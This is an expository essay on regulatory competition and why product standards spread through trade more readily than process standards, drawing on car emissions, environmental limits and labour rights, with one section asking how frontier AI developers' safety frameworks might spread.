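# Product standards, process standards and the spread of frontier AI safety practices

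## Regulatory competition and the difference between product and process standards

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules in response to the mobility of firms, capital and goods. A manufacturer unhappy with one state's pollution law can build its next plant elsewhere, and an exporter has to meet the rules of the countries where it sells. One government's rules can therefore affect another's. Economists, lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether this pressure makes rules stricter or weaker, and much of the disagreement arises because they have different kinds of rule in mind. Product standards govern the product itself, such as what a car emits, while process standards govern how it is made, such as what the car factory emits. A common view in this research is that trade helps product standards spread between jurisdictions but does much less for process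 standards. This view is now relevant to artificial intelligence because a number of companies have published commitments on how they test, guard and release their most capable models, and it is uncertain how widely other companies and governments will adopt these practices.

### Two effects named after US states

The pessimistic model of regulatory competition comes from company law. An American business can take its charter from any state and operate in all the others. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how states that wanted the revenue from chartering relaxed their requirements, and how Delaware, whose rules suit managers best, won the competition. Scholars began to speak of a "Delaware effect" wherever they suspected a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules in turn to keep or attract business. As trade barriers fell, critics of globalisation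 predicted the same race between countries over labour and environmental law.

A charter is unusually easy to move, though, because a firm can file papers in Delaware while its offices and workers stay where they are. Spar and Yoffie, whose argument Vogel and Kagan summarise, think multinational firms are most likely to weaken rules when products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, differences across borders are large, firms have little money sunk in their existing sites, and moving is cheap. Incorporation comes close to meeting all four conditions, unlike operating a steel mill.

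Vogel had proposed the opposite model, the California effect, in an earlier book, *Trading Up* (1995). When a large, rich market has strict rules, firms from elsewhere redesign their goods so they can sell there. They would then rather make one version than two, which gives them a reason to ask their own government for the same rules. Those rules would also hurt domestic rivals that never exported and have yet to adapt. Environmental groups want the rules for other reasons, and scholars call this alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that both gain when the state bans liquor sales. The legal scholar Peter Swire added that strict standards also spread because, once producers meet one somewhere, nobody can easily claim that it is technically impossible or ruinously expensive.

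Based on the studies available to them, Vogel and Kagan expect the effect mainly where the strict market is large compared with the lax one, where adapting costs little relative to the value of access, and where a country's main export market has the tougher rules. They also expect it more for product standards than for rules about production. They use the term only for market pressure, which excludes treaties and bodies such as the European Union that can impose a common rule by vote. The distinction matters because market pressure often works together with these other mechanisms, as it did in the case that gave the effect its name.

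### How California's car rules spread

In 1959, before any federal limits on car exhaust existed, California's legislature ordered the state's public health department to set some, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Federal officials soon worried about what would happen if every state did the same. James Quigley, an assistant secretary of the federal health department, told a Senate panel in 1965 that "you would go out of your mind" designing engines for Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania under separate laws.

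The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a study that Congress requested, describes how California kept the power to set its own emission limits for new cars. In 1967 carmakers argued for a single national standard. Congress largely agreed and barred the states from setting exhaust limits for new cars. But California's delegation won an exception for any state that had adopted limits before 30 March 1966, and only California had. California must still apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver for each new standard. The agency must grant it unless it finds that California acted arbitrarily in judging its rules at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state has no compelling need for them, or that carmakers could not feasibly meet them in time. California had received more than 100 waivers by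 2025.

Since 1977, ten years after it created the exception, Congress has allowed other states with approved air-quality plans to adopt California's limits, provided they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. The House committee that drafted the provision reasoned that the burden would be modest, since manufacturers had to build cars to the California standard anyway. No carmaker was likely to stop selling cars in the state, which now has some 40 million people. In 1990 Congress also forbade the copying states to do anything that would create a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one. An appeals court later noted that carmakers ended up with two standards, having sought a single one because they feared 51.

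New York and Massachusetts were the first to use the option, in the early 1990s, mostly because they needed cleaner air to meet federal air-quality limits. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards by the spring of 2025. California's regulators estimate that these places and California together account for 39.7% of new car and light-truck registrations.

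Meanwhile, California kept tightening its emissions limits. Its 1990 low-emission-vehicle programme set a fleet average, so a manufacturer could sell some dirtier cars if it sold enough cleaner ones. The permitted average for one class of pollutants in ordinary cars fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. Carmakers protested that they could not meet the limits in the time allowed, but the National Research Council found that they went on to exceed expectations. The programme also required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales by 1998 and 10% by 2003, but this requirement failed. Regulators had expected batteries to make an electric car cost about $1,350 more than a petrol one, but by 2000 their staff put the difference at around $20,000.

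In 1996 California's regulators dropped the electric-car quota for 1998 to 2002. In exchange, the seven carmakers covered by the quota agreed to sell low-emission cars nationwide, several years before federal law could have required it. So a California standard went national through a bargain over a different California rule that had proved too expensive. Economies of scale alone had not been enough. As late as 1990, members of Congress were still describing two sorts of car, one for California and one for the other 49 states.

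The carmakers' conduct only partly fits the theory. They wanted a single rule, but as a group they did not want California's. The National Research Council records that manufacturers objected to other states adopting it, arguing that it added cost and complexity for little improvement in air quality, and that some of these disputes ended in court. The resistance has continued. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Congress rescinded California's authority to end sales of new petrol cars after 2035 in a 2025 decision that followed lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and others. California is contesting that decision. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped the EPA from sending Congress four more of the state's waivers for possible repeal. These disputes matter to the theory because a large market can pull other jurisdictions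 toward its rule only while it has the legal power to make one.

Even so, strict car rules did spread. New cars sold in 2004 emitted 95 to 99% less per mile than those of 1967, and California usually moved before the EPA on passenger cars, though the EPA usually led on heavy diesel engines. Canada tightened its limits in step with the United States. The European Union settled on car standards close to those of its greener members, although its common institutions drove the change, rather than the market as in Vogel's model. The case cannot establish that California leads in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, examined the cost of complying with all kinds of pollution control in each state between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". Cars may therefore be special, perhaps because they carry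 their source of pollution with them across state lines.

### A car's exhaust and a car factory's exhaust

A product standard is a rule about the properties of the thing sold, such as a limit on the grams of nitrogen oxides that leave a car's tailpipe per mile. Compliance can in principle be checked on the product itself, so any laboratory with the right equipment, in any country, can test the car without knowing who made it. A process standard is a rule about how a thing is made, whether or not the process leaves a trace in the product. A limit on solvent fumes from a car factory's paint shop is one example. If two factories make identical cars but only one has expensive filters on its chimneys, no test of the cars will show which factory made which.

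The definition includes the words "whether or not" because some process standards detectably affect the product and others do not. A hygiene rule for a slaughterhouse is a process standard because it governs what the producer does rather than what it delivers, but breaches may leave bacteria in the meat, which an importing country can test for. Breaching a rule on sick pay for the slaughterhouse's workers would leave no such evidence in the meat.

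The boundaries of product standards are also unclear. An inspector enforcing California's fleet average would need the manufacturer's sales figures as well as the test results, because the average depends on how many of each car the company sells. The electric-car quota raised the same difficulty. In 1993 the EPA held that a required share of zero-emission sales was not an emission standard, but by 1999 it firmly held that it was. Federal appeals courts agreed with the later view. Both rules applied to a company's whole range, but every component of them referred to something measurable on a car.

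Scharpf (2010) argues in *Community and Autonomy* that the difference matters for trade because free-trade law generally lets a country keep out harmful products but not harmless products made in a way it dislikes. A strict production rule therefore, he argues, burdens the country's own firms but not their foreign competitors.

### Firms that comply everywhere and governments that copy

Scholars distinguish two kinds of spread, and the car case includes both. *De jure* spread occurs when a government copies another's rule, as New York did when it wrote California's limits into its own regulations. *De facto* spread occurs when firms apply a rule in places where no law yet requires it, as the carmakers did when they agreed to sell low-emission cars in states that had no such requirement.

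The terms are now most familiar from work on the European Union. Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" closely resembles Vogel's California effect, with the EU as the large strict market. The standard example in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum 2025) is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy statutes, which is de jure spread, and companies such as Apple and Google chose to apply its standards to their users worldwide, which is de facto spread. Bradford attributes de facto spread partly to what she calls non-divisibility, where a firm applies the strict rule everywhere because running a separate version for other markets would cost too much. Data flows are hard to split by country, but cars turned out to be easier, which helps explain why carmakers could go on building two kinds.

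Neither event guarantees the other. A firm may sell one strict version everywhere because it is convenient, even if no foreign legislature adopts the rule, and it can stop when that is no longer convenient. A government may copy a statute word for word and then fail to enforce it. Whether the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, will spread in either way is disputed. Crum is doubtful, partly because the Act leaves so much to procedures still under development, and expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another rather than follow the EU.

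### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. A frontier safety framework is the company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do when they reach set thresholds. The frameworks differ in length and in how firm their commitments are, but they contain similar elements.

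First, staff or outside evaluators test whether a model could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or carry out AI research with little human involvement. The framework then sets capability thresholds at which the company promises to take stronger precautions or hold back. Some precautions concern security, especially for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's consent. Other precautions concern release. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. The last part of the framework covers internal governance, including who may approve a launch, who answers to the board, how employees can raise an alarm, and what outsiders get to see.

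Developers first wrote these policies for themselves, so terms from trade don't fit them exactly. A policy can spread when another developer adopts a similar one, when a developer applies the same practices in every country where it operates, or when a legislature makes a voluntary commitment legally binding.

The parts also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. A customer, or a regulator with an ordinary account, can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen. Nobody can tell from the chatbot's answers how well its developer guards the weights, or whether anyone tested for dangerous capabilities before the company's own engineers began using the model. These latter practices seem closer to rules for a car factory's paint shop than to limits on tailpipe emissions. Are these commitments process standards in the trade literature's sense, and if so, how should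 we expect them to spread?

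## Why product rules can spread through trade and process rules usually do not

The argument that a strict process standard burdens only a country's own firms goes back at least to 1993. That year, the law professor Richard Stewart pointed out in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* that those firms also bear the burden in export markets. A limit on water pollution raises a factory's costs on everything it makes, wherever it sells the goods, and the country cannot cancel that disadvantage by acting alone.

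The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed a fuller theory from the same distinction in a 1997 essay. Studies of European integration had disagreed widely about whether open markets weaken regulation, and Scharpf suspected that many of them were right, but about different kinds of rules.

### Exclusion and certification

Scharpf describes two mechanisms that protect product standards. The simpler one is excluding substandard imports. Trade agreements restrict import barriers but allow exceptions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the base of world trade law, allows measures necessary to protect the life or health of people, animals and plants, and the European Community's treaty had similar exceptions. A country that can keep out substandard goods has no need to weaken its rule, because its firms don't have to compete with them in the home market.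 If that market is large, the California effect can follow.

The other mechanism is certification. Buyers often cannot judge a product's quality and have good reason to distrust the seller. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that better products may then disappear from the market, since nobody will pay extra for quality they cannot confirm. A strict public standard, backed by inspection, can assure buyers of that quality. Firms that operate under it win customers, and other governments tighten their own rules so that their firms can compete.

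Scharpf gives an example from banking. Banks that lend to one another care whether the borrower holds enough capital to survive losses. In 1988, largely under pressure from the US Federal Reserve, a group of central banks agreed in Basle on minimum capital levels. Countries outside the group then raised their requirements too, though they were not obliged to, because their banks would otherwise have been at a disadvantage when borrowing from other banks.

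California's power to exclude dirtier cars was enough to spread its car standards. Scharpf points out that certification cannot explain the spread. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone but gives the individual buyer almost nothing, so buyers were indifferent, and California had no large carmakers that stood to gain.

Neither mechanism helps a rule that raises production costs without changing the product. The strict country cannot turn away goods from laxer factories, and self-interested buyers have no reason to pay more for the cleaner firm's goods. The strict country's firms gain nothing in the market from the extra cost, so there is economic pressure to weaken the rule.

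The difference also affects negotiations between governments. When countries can block each other's goods, differing product standards split the market, and exporters everywhere want a common rule. Strict countries can hold out for a strict rule because they keep their own if the talks fail. Differing process standards do not obstruct trade, so a lax country gains no market access by agreeing to a common one and may lose a cost advantage. Stewart adds that even when governments agree on a process standard, compliance is much harder to monitor.

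### The same ten dollars on a product and in a factory

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 units a year, 30,000 of them in a state that adopts a strict product standard. Compliance costs $10 a unit, and running two versions would add $900,000 a year. If the firm makes every unit to the strict standard, it spends $1.0 million. If it makes two versions, it spends $300,000 on compliance and $900,000 on running both, or $1.2 million. A single compliant version is cheaper, so the buyers of the other 70,000 units also get the strict product, although no law where they live requires it.

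The firm is comparing the $700,000 cost of upgrading the 70,000 units that don't legally need it with the $900,000 cost of creating a second version. At $10 a unit, a single version is cheaper as long as the strict state buys more than 10,000 of the 100,000 units. If the state buys 30,000, a single version is cheaper until compliance costs about $12.86 a unit. The firm would leave the strict state if it earned less than about $33 a unit there before compliance costs. Carmakers that kept building two kinds of car presumably found the split cheaper than this firm does.

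The calculation also assumes that the strict state can turn away units that fail the test. Otherwise the firm would sell its old version everywhere and spend nothing on compliance. Compliance still hurts the firm abroad, where local rivals that don't export to the strict state can undercut it by up to $10 a unit.

Now suppose the strict state regulates the factory instead. A factory there makes 100,000 units, sells 30,000 at home and exports the rest. It pays $10 on every unit, or $1.0 million in total, the same as before. A foreign rival that sells identical units in both markets pays nothing, even on the units it sells in the strict state. This would still be true if the strict state bought 90,000 units instead of 30,000, so the size of its market does not affect what the rival pays. A company with plants in both countries can follow the local rule in each without making a second version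 of the product.

Some companies will still want the strict process standard to spread. Scharpf notes that large multinationals tend to use the most modern production methods everywhere, and that they would lose economies of scale by going back to older methods wherever the law allowed. They may therefore support strict common rules that less advanced competitors will struggle to meet. Vogel and Kagan see the same "Baptists and bootleggers" alliance in the United States, where companies with plants in states with strict rules have often pressed for federal pollution limits that would bind competitors elsewhere. They leave open whether this outweighs lobbying for weaker rules. Either way, a government has to act, because the market does not force the rival in the factory example to change.

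The factory example assumes that states cannot refuse goods because of how they were made, that buyers do not pay more for goods made a certain way, that the rule costs enough to matter, and that the harm from production stays local. Each assumption is open to a serious objection.

### States cannot refuse goods for how producers made them

Stewart wrote that bans or special duties based on production methods were "probably illegal under international trade law". The main authority was a 1991 GATT ruling against an American ban on tuna from Mexican boats that did not follow US limits on killing dolphins. But treaties and their interpretation can change, and governments have sometimes imposed such conditions anyway, as the European Community did with furs from animals caught in leg-hold traps. If the law lets a country refuse goods because of how they were produced, its process standards gain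 some of the leverage that product standards have over foreign producers.

In the example, an import ban would protect only the home factory's 30,000 domestic sales, leaving it $10 a unit worse off on its 70,000 exports. Holzinger, in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, also judges barriers of this kind practically impossible in general, even where they are legal, because the importing country can seldom monitor foreign production. Changing trade law would not solve that problem.

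Some process standards avoid the difficulty because they apply to equipment that is itself traded. Workplace safety rules govern production, but in a modern factory much of the safety is built into the machines. Machine tool manufacturers want to sell one design across Europe, and differing national safety rules would prevent this. A workplace safety rule therefore acts as a product standard for machine tools, while remaining a process standard for the goods they make. Scharpf uses this to explain why some European workplace safety directives set high levels of protection when his theory would otherwise predict low ones.

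### Buyers do not pay for production qualities

Scharpf states this premise only for "purely self-interested consumers", and a footnote lists cases in which buyers have cared about more than the product. Americans looked for the union label on clothes, and Germans looked for the Blue Angel mark on ecologically better goods. Some investors applied ethical criteria when choosing shares. Motorists boycotted Shell's petrol over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, at sea. Scharpf accepts that some aspects of process standards can become "productified" in this way, meaning that a production rule affects sales as a feature of the product would. The objection is strong because it requires no change in trade law.

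*What Have We Learned?* (Scharpf 2001) gives exceptions a larger part in the theory, adding cases in which buyers care, for their own sake, how a product is made. After the BSE (mad cow disease) scare, beef eaters wanted to know how farmers had fed their cattle. In many services the customer consumes the process itself, so the distinction between product and process has little meaning. When buyers care about the process, competition may push standards upward, and producers in countries with lax rules may support a strict common rule because they fear boycotts.

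Holzinger's analysis suggests a more modest effect. If consumers in a strict country prefer domestic goods because domestic factories are cleaner, this has the same effect as a trade barrier. The country's firms keep their home market and remain at a disadvantage abroad. That protects the strict rule where it already exists, but it spreads the rule only if foreign producers want those customers enough to change their own factories. In the example, the rival would need enough of the 30,000 buyers in the strict state to pay a premium that covered its cost of cleaner production. It would also have to convince them that it had changed its methods, which they couldn't verify from the product itself.

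### The rule costs enough to matter

Vogel's main reply to fears of a race to the bottom is that environmental rules usually cost little to follow. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, report his view that compliance in all but a handful of industries has not cost enough to make rich countries choose between competitiveness and a clean environment. If the factory rule in the example cost ten cents a unit instead of $10, the home factory would pay $10,000 a year on its 100,000 units, and hardly any company would move a factory to save that amount.

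Scharpf largely accepts the point and uses it to narrow the theory. The pressure should be strongest in industries that face foreign competition and where the rule adds substantially to total costs. Scharpf conservatively estimates that more than half of all jobs in modern economies in 1997 were in industries where local producers served local customers without foreign competition.

Most studies had found no strong causal link between strict environmental rules and poor competitiveness, but Stewart argued that the harm could still be real, partly because the investments and innovations that firms give up are hard to count. Vogel and Kagan add that governments may hold their standards below what citizens want because they fear losing business, even if the fear is unfounded. A cheap rule can therefore still be politically difficult. Low cost can also help a strict rule survive at home, but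 it gives foreign governments no positive reason to copy it.

Expensive rules can also survive. In Scharpf's account, whether they do depends on the relative strength of economic pressure and political resistance, and a rule's purpose affects which is stronger. A government that bans an activity the public considers harmful in itself, such as drug dealing or child labor, intends to lose that business. Scharpf notes that countries also keep some environmental rules that clearly drive certain kinds of production abroad.

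Taxes on capital are the opposite case. They are meant to raise revenue and fail if the capital leaves. Most labour rules fall in between, because a government that limits working hours wants to improve the jobs and would fail if the jobs disappeared. Two process standards that cost the same can therefore have different prospects.

### Production harm stays local

Scharpf's theory concerns harms that a national government could deal with by itself, such as dirty air around a factory. Foreigners have little reason to care about these harms, except to complain that a lax rule gives competitors an unfair advantage. Scharpf sets aside cross-border pollution and global problems such as damage to the ozone layer, because no country could ever have solved them alone.

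Many production harms do cross borders, however, which gives other countries a reason to want stricter rules at the source. A country downwind of a foreign power station with lax standards suffers from the pollution whether or not it buys the electricity, but suffering alone gives it no leverage over the station. Vogel and Kagan describe a study by the political scientist Beth Simmons of rules against money laundering, which follow this pattern. The large financial centres suffer when other places accept criminal money, but those places have no incentive to copy the strict rules and may profit from staying lax. The financial centres therefore worked through international institutions to force the others to adopt similar rules. Simmons attributes the resulting rise in standards to political power, whereas the California effect works through market pressure.

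### Staying local and racing down

If strict process standards do not spread through trade, they might still survive in the countries that adopt them, or competition might gradually weaken them there too. People who say that process standards "do not travel" often fail to distinguish these two outcomes. Holzinger and Sommerer separate them in a table of hypotheses, which applies when compliance costs are significant and firms do not generally move to find a cleaner environment.

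| | Product standards | Process standards | Standards that do not affect trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries may block imports on environmental grounds | Race to the top or to the bottom | Different levels coexist | Different levels coexist |
| Mutual recognition | Race to the bottom | Race to the bottom | Different levels coexist |

Under mutual recognition, a country must admit goods that meet the rules of the country they come from. A strict country can no longer turn away goods that fail its own test, so even product standards lose their protection. Process standards stay at different levels across countries when the strict country can defend its market, and fall when it cannot.

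The argument comes from Holzinger's earlier work, which models two countries choosing between a high and a low standard for a shared environmental good, such as clean air. A country supplies two units of the good under a high standard and one under a low standard, and both countries benefit from every unit, whoever supplies it. Each unit costs *c* to supply and is worth *b* to each country, with *b* above *c* in the greener country and below *c* in the other. For example, *c* could be 10, with *b* at 12 in the greener country and 7 in the other.

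If trade has no effect, the two countries choose different standards. The greener country chooses the high standard whatever its neighbour does, because the extra unit costs it 10 and is worth 12 to it. Its neighbour chooses the low standard, because the same unit is worth only 7 to it. Together they supply three units, so the greener country ends up with 3 × 12 − 20 = 16 and its neighbour with 3 × 7 − 10 = 11.

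Free trade adds a competition effect, *e*, which the lax country gains and the strict country loses whenever their standards differ. If *e* is 5, the greener country gets 11 by staying strict alone but would get 2 × 12 − 10 = 14 by lowering its standard. So it lowers its standard, and the two countries get 14 and 4. If both had chosen the high standard, they would have got 28 and 8, but each would then have been tempted to undercut the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it produces the race to the bottom shown in the lower row of the table.

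The greener country gives up its strict rule only if the competition effect, *e*, is larger than its net benefit from an extra unit, *b* − *c*, which here is 2. If *e* were smaller than that, the country would keep the rule even under completely free trade. Vogel's observation about modest compliance costs amounts to a claim that *e* is below this threshold for most environmental rules.

If the greener country can refuse goods from lax factories, its firms gain sales at home that offset what they lose abroad. The payoffs return to 16 and 11, and the two standards coexist again. Product standards have a further advantage when countries can block imports, because firms save money if one version satisfies both countries. If that saving is worth 5 to each country, the neighbour gets 13 by matching the high standard and 11 by staying low. Both countries now do best with the high standard and only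 need to coordinate. In another version that Holzinger analyses, one country exports and the other imports. The exporter prefers a common low standard, so a product standard could move up or down, as the table allows. The two predictions for process standards are the same in both versions.

Holzinger's games treat clean air as a shared good, so they do not assume that production harm stays local, yet process standards still do not spread through trade. The greener country could pay its neighbour to adopt one. Moving from coexistence to a common high standard would raise the greener country's payoff by 12 and lower its neighbour's by 3, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. This would require an agreement and some assurance that the neighbour will keep to it.

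Holzinger and Sommerer argue that the upper row of the table describes the real world, because European and world trade law often let countries block imports for health or environmental reasons. This is convincing for product standards but less so for process standards, since these legal exceptions mostly concern what a product does after it arrives. Scharpf denies that countries in the European market could refuse goods because of how they were made, and Holzinger doubted in an earlier article that countries could enforce such a refusal. If they are right, process standards belong in the lower row, where the theory predicts decline. If process standards remain strict anyway, the reason would have to be low costs, loyal buyers or political resistance.

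If process standards merely stay local, strict countries should keep their rules while lax ones ignore them. If competition pushes process standards down, strict countries should loosen theirs, most of all in industries where foreign competition is strong and compliance is expensive. Holzinger and Sommerer's own figures fit neither prediction well, since the 24 countries they studied tightened their environmental limits far more often than they relaxed them.

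## What happened to environmental and labour standards under trade

Holzinger and Sommerer tracked 17 environmental limits from 1970 to 2005 in 21 European countries, the United States, Mexico and Japan. Each limit is a number, such as the grams of lead allowed in a litre of petrol, so any change makes the rule either stricter or looser. They counted 918 changes, 865 of which made the rule stricter.

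Six of the limits are product standards. They cover the sulphur in gas oil, the lead in petrol, the noise of lorries and three pollutants in car exhaust. Eight are process standards, of which three cover air emissions from large combustion plants, such as power stations, and five cover what factories discharge into water. The last three, on motorway noise and the recycling of glass and paper, have no direct effect on trade.

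| Kind of limit | Limits studied | Changes | Stricter | Looser | Share stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards | 6 | 569 | 550 | 19 | 97% |
| Process standards | 8 | 253 | 229 | 24 | 91% |
| Standards that do not affect trade | 3 | 96 | 86 | 10 | 90% |

Process limits moved in the strict direction almost as consistently as product limits, but they moved much less often. Over the 35 years, the 24 countries together changed each product limit an average of 95 times and each process limit an average of 32 times. Limits that do not affect trade also changed an average of 32 times. By this count, trade neither slowed nor sped up changes to process limits.

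Sixteen of the 19 looser product limits were for nitrogen oxides from cars, and none of these 16 allowed more pollution than before. The EU had changed its procedure for measuring exhaust, and five countries had switched from the American test to the European one. The new procedure gave higher readings, so governments raised the legal limits to match.

Of the 24 looser process limits, 23 concerned factory waste water. Holzinger and Sommerer trace these largely to Mexico and eastern Europe. Most eastern European governments had set extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation and never applied them. In the 1990s they replaced them with limits that factories could meet. A count of laws treats the first step as progress and the second as a retreat, although neither is good evidence of how clean the water was.

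The count also treats a country's first limit as a step up, however lax, which makes the process standards look better than they are. With 24 countries, first adoptions can account for at most 24 of the upward changes in any one limit, unless a country repealed a limit and later restored it. At least 406 of the 550 upward changes in product limits must therefore have tightened an existing rule. For process limits, the minimum is only 48 of 229, and 47 of those concern combustion plants. The true figure may be much higher, but the totals are also consistent with most countries having set a waste-water limit once and never changed it.

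The choice of rules may also matter. The project behind the data covered 40 environmental policies, and Holzinger and Sommerer kept the 17 they could compare as numbers. That was sensible for measuring the direction of change, but it leaves out rules that require a firm to train its staff, keep records or admit inspectors. Many process standards take this form, and a government can weaken them without changing any number.

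### Joint rules and domestic politics

To find out why the limits rose, Holzinger and Sommerer tested which features of a country were associated with more upward changes. Neither trade openness (exports plus imports as a share of the economy) nor inflows of foreign investment had a statistically significant link to product or process standards. Freer trade rules, as measured by an index, were associated with stricter product standards, as the theory predicts, but not with stricter process standards. The link to product standards weakened when Holzinger and Sommerer allowed for other influences, and they treat it as insignificant.

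Membership of international bodies mattered more. EU members tightened product limits more often than other countries did, but membership had no clear effect on process limits. Countries that joined more international environmental agreements and organisations tightened process limits more often, but the link to product limits was not significant.

This fits what the EU had chosen to regulate. It had set common limits for all six product standards but for only three of the eight process standards. A single 1988 directive covered those three, which limit sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from combustion plants. Across the whole sample, governments tightened or introduced these three limits 119 times and loosened them once. They tightened or introduced the five waste-water limits, which the EU had not harmonised, 110 times and loosened them 23 times.

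Domestic politics also seems to have played a part. Countries with a national Greenpeace office made upward changes in process limits at roughly double the rate of countries without one, but there was no significant difference for product limits. Greenpeace presumably opens offices where many people already care about pollution, so the office may not be the cause. The success of green parties and the existence of an environment ministry had no significant effect.

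Holzinger and Sommerer call the overall pattern a "race to Brussels". Firms and governments that fear being undercut can ask for a common rule, which works like a cartel except that members cannot legally cheat. In the 1980s a large German car company suggested to the environment minister that Germany make catalytic converters the norm, provided the requirement applied across the European Community. The company hoped to profit from its technology without facing cheaper rivals that did not have to use it.

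The same reasoning could apply to power stations, but fear of competition is hard to separate from other motives. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides drift across borders, so neighbouring countries had another reason to want a common limit. Some countries also acted before the EU did. Five of the 24 countries limited nitrogen oxides from combustion plants in 1983, and 12 did by 1987, the year before the directive. Holzinger and Sommerer accept that their data cannot show which motive was decisive, and suggest detailed case studies instead.

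The theory was half right. As Scharpf and others expected, trade did not raise process standards. But the decline that the theory predicted did not happen either, probably because of joint rule-making and domestic politics, which the market model leaves out. Competition may still have slowed the rise in standards. For example, a government that would otherwise have halved a pollution limit might have cut it by only a tenth for fear of losing factories, and this would still count as a tightening in the data.

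### Car exporters and their customers

Trade openness is a crude test of the California effect because it includes trade with countries that have no exhaust limits and trade in products unrelated to cars, such as coffee or insurance. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, argue that earlier studies gave weak results partly for this reason. The effect should depend on how many cars and car parts a country sells to places with strict car rules.

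They tested this on up to 147 developing countries. Each country was scored from 0 (no exhaust standard, or one weaker than the EU's first "Euro 1" limits) to 4 (the equivalent of Euro 4). Countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets in 2003 to 2007 had stricter standards of their own in 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in these exports, weighted by the strictness of the buyers' rules, raised the odds of a standard one step higher by 90%. General openness to trade made no significant difference.

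The link also held when each country was compared with its own past between 1993 and 2008, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography. Foreign investment in the car industry was associated with stricter rules in the 2008 comparison but not in this tougher test, for which the investment data had many gaps.

Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied whether and when 129 countries adopted their first comprehensive exhaust standard, the kind that required catalytic converters, between 1980 and 2000. Countries were more likely to adopt one in a given year if a larger share of their car exports had gone to countries with such standards the year before. They were also more likely to adopt one if their position in export markets was weak, which Saikawa takes as a sign of pressure from rival exporters. The link to importing countries'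 standards was statistically less certain when Saikawa looked at rich and developing countries separately.

The history behind these figures follows the theory closely. In 1970 the United States ordered a 90% cut in exhaust pollutants, though it delayed enforcement until 1983. Japan, which needed the American market, was enforcing its own version by 1978. Germany and Britain, Europe's large car exporters, proposed that Europe copy the American limits, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the plan. China adopted European limits in 2000. Managers and officials there told Saikawa that car firms with the cleaner technology had lobbied for the limits, while many domestic firms opposed them. By 2009, 67 countries had such standards, 36 of them developing countries, and none had repealed them.

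Studies that directly measure trade with strict markets support what the theory predicts for product standards. There is no equally good test for environmental process standards. Perkins and Neumayer describe the evidence on these as mixed, and cite a study by Lovely and Popp in which developing countries that were more open to trade adopted process standards for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides earlier. That result is some evidence against the claim that trade does nothing to promote process standards, although openness may have helped by giving those countries access to cleaner equipment rather than by putting pressure on their governments.

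### Labour rights in the statute book and in the factory

Researchers have applied the more precise method to labour rights, which are process standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied collective rights, such as forming unions, bargaining and striking, in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They scored each country separately on its laws and on how employers and officials behaved in practice. The scores come from a team of coders who looked for 37 types of violation in reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and an international union federation.

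For each country, they then averaged the scores of its export customers, giving more weight to those that bought more. Egypt, for example, scored 12.5 out of 28.5 for its labour laws in 2002. Its customers, led by the United States, Italy and Britain, averaged 23.1. If trade pulls a country's standards towards those of its customers, Egypt's laws should improve over the following years.

Across the sample, a customer average one point higher went with a law score about 0.3 points higher three years later, a sizeable difference given that law scores had a standard deviation of only 2.3. Total trade had no significant effect. The link between customer averages and law scores held when Greenhill and colleagues checked whether importers simply choose suppliers with good labour laws. It was less robust when they compared countries only with their own past, where they report a significant link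 only after dropping income and population from the model.

Greenhill and colleagues think that much of the pressure comes through brands rather than import bans. After reports of abuse at its suppliers in the 1990s, Nike began auditing them against a code of conduct. Its suppliers came to include more than 700 factories in 47 countries with about 700,000 workers, while Nike itself employed fewer than 25,000 people. Campaigners could damage a company even when they could not inspect the distant factories it bought from. This is an exception to the premise that buyers do not care how goods are made, and it probably works best for goods from well-known brands.

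Labour practices in exporting countries followed the standards of their customers much less closely than labour laws did. The link was statistically significant only after three years, and it disappeared when Greenhill and colleagues controlled for cultural ties and membership of international organisations, or for events that affected all countries in the same year. Changing factory practices may take stronger pressure than changing laws. *Where Is the Tipping Point?*, a study of broader human rights practices in 136 countries from 1982 to 2004, found that trade spread better practices only when the importing countries' average respect for rights was high enough.

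In *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), Davies and Vadlamannati used the same underlying labour data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They asked whether countries respond to one another's standards as rivals for foreign investment. Across 148 countries between 1985 and 2002, a one-point fall in other countries' average score, weighted towards larger economies, led a country to lower its own by about 0.41 points. The response was clearer in enforcement than in law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. They found much the same in the published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), which covers 135 countries.

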